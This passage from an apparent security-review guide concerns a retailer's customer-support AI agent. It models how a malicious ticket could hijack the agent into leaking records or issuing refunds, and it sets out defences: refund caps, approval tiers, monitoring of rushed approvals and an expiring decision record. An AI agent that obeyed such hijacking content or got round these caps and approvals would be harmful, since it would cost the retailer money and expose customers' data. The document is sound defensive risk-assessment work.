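| Records open to someone who controls the agent's software for four hours | 400,000 | 480, at 120 tickets an hour |
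| Largest refund without approval | €500 | €50 |
| Largest automatic loss in four hours | €3.6 million | €2,000, or €4,000 if midnight falls within them |

The chance of a hijack hasn't changed, because the model and the tickets are the same. The largest possible loss in one day has fallen by a factor of 1,800. At full speed the agent could issue forty €50 refunds and reach the cap in 80 seconds. The payment system would then block further refunds that day, so limiting the day's loss no longer depends on staff reacting quickly.

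Over several days, the possible loss still depends on how often employees check the refunds. From Friday evening to Monday morning, the agent works on four dates and could pay out €8,000, more than the owner has accepted. If an employee checks the refunds every morning, weekends included, the agent can pay out at most €4,000 between checks.

### A real company's tiers

IMDA describes a similar approach at Dayos, a business automation company that replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

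| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms; a reviewer samples its decisions biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live deployments, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The retailer's design follows the same pattern. The agent issues small refunds automatically, needs approval for larger ones, and may not change card details. Dayos's third question is particularly useful because an approval step that nobody has time to perform properly is worse than a simple cap.

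Dayos's sorting also shows how easily a risky action can end up in the lowest tier. It treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible. But if an attacker has taken over an employee's account, the attacker confirms the action, and staff can't undo what the attacker reads before being noticed. Granting an access request also presumably changes someone's permissions, which Dayos doesn't otherwise let the agent do.

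Biweekly sampling wouldn't be enough for the retailer either. If it means every two weeks, €28,000 could leave between checks.

### What could still go wrong

A customer can falsely report a broken item without hijacking the agent, and this is far more likely to succeed than a malicious ticket, which works one time in a thousand. Because refunds go only to the original card, fraudsters can recover no more than they spent, but they keep the goods. The retailer had this problem before it had an agent, and the daily cap limits how much worse the agent can make it.

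An attacker who takes over a customer's account can see that customer's record through the agent. This adds little risk if the account page already shows the same details, so the retailer should make sure the agent doesn't reveal anything else, such as staff notes.

Attackers could exploit the cap itself. Forty false claims early in the morning could use up the day's €2,000, leaving honest customers to wait for an employee. An alert when refunds reach €1,000 would give staff time to investigate before the cap is reached.

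Employees may also approve large refunds without reading them. Those refunds don't count towards the €2,000, so the redesign's figures no longer apply once an approver stops paying attention. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. If an employee approves forty refunds in two minutes, the retailer should assume the employee didn't read them.

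Finally, the service that issues the short-lived credentials can still reach all 400,000 records, so the retailer has to protect it.

### What the retailer gives up

Suppose the retailer handles 100 refund requests a day. Sixty are for €50 or less and average €25, so they total €1,500 and fit within the cap. The other forty need an employee. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work a day, and customers who write at night have to wait until morning.

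At €30 an hour, the extra work costs about €22,000 a year. The approvals alone would be worth that if they prevented a €3.6 million loss with more than about a 0.6% chance of happening each year. They would also prevent smaller, more likely losses, which strengthens the case for them.

The cap will delay more refunds at busy times. If small refunds doubled after Christmas, they would come to €3,000 a day and about forty of them would have to wait. The owner will be tempted to raise the cap in January, which is reasonable if the new cap goes through the same review and staff check more often.

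Some requests will also be harder to handle. The agent can't help someone who asks about a present that another customer bought, and it can't refund a card that the customer has since cancelled. It also won't detect that fifty people have reported the same faulty kettle, because it can access only one customer's data at a time. A separate report without names could show that pattern.

### The decision record

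The reviewer can reach one of three decisions:

- **Approve** if no answer blocks launch and the owner accepts the remaining risk.
- **Approve with conditions** if no answer blocks launch but some work remains. Each condition needs a person, a deadline and a consequence for missing it.
- **Refuse** if any answer blocks launch. A promise to fix the problem afterwards isn't a condition, because the attack path would be open in the meantime.

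The first design gets a refusal. The redesign gets approval with conditions once tests confirm that its limits work.

The six agencies might still disagree with approving this agent. They recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and this agent reads personal data. A retailer that followed their advice strictly would keep customer records away from the agent and have it answer only general questions. Approval is defensible because an attacker who hijacks a ticket can reach only one customer's record and the limit on losses has been tested, but the retailer should state in the review that it has departed from the agencies' advice.

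Whoever accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to spend as much as the retailer could lose, so accepting a possible €5,000 loss should require the authority to approve a €5,000 invoice. The reviewer shouldn't be the one to accept the risk, because that would give them a reason to defend the decision later. Customers can't sign off on the risk to their data, so the record should state separately what they could lose and how the retailer would tell them.

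| Entry | Illustrative record |
|---|---|
| System | Customer-support agent, with exact versions of the model, prompt and tools |
| Decision | Approve with conditions |
| Tests passed before launch | The payment system refused a €51 automatic refund, a refund to another card, and a refund that would have exceeded the daily cap |
| Conditions | For two weeks the agent drafts refunds and staff issue them; after that, an employee checks refunds every morning. If anyone misses a check, the agent goes back to drafting |
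| Accepted loss | Up to €4,000 between checks |
| Risk to customers | One person's details per hijacked ticket; the retailer tells that person within a day of finding out |
| Accepted by | Head of customer service, by name |
| Departures from guidance | The agent handles personal data |
| Expires | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, a tool, a data source, a credential or a limit changes, or after any incident |

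The two weeks of drafting follow a common pattern. The survey behind *Securing Agentic AI* suggested that many agents start with read-only access and gain narrow permission to make changes once they prove reliable.

*Securing Agentic AI* warns that models and software libraries change so often that a security assessment can be out of date within days. The record therefore lists changes that end the approval before its expiry date. The date is still necessary because attackers' methods improve even when the retailer changes nothing.

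The retailer should also enforce the expiry date automatically. The service that issues the agent's credentials can refuse to issue any that allow refunds after 30 June. If nobody has renewed the review by then, the agent can still answer questions, but employees have to issue every refund.
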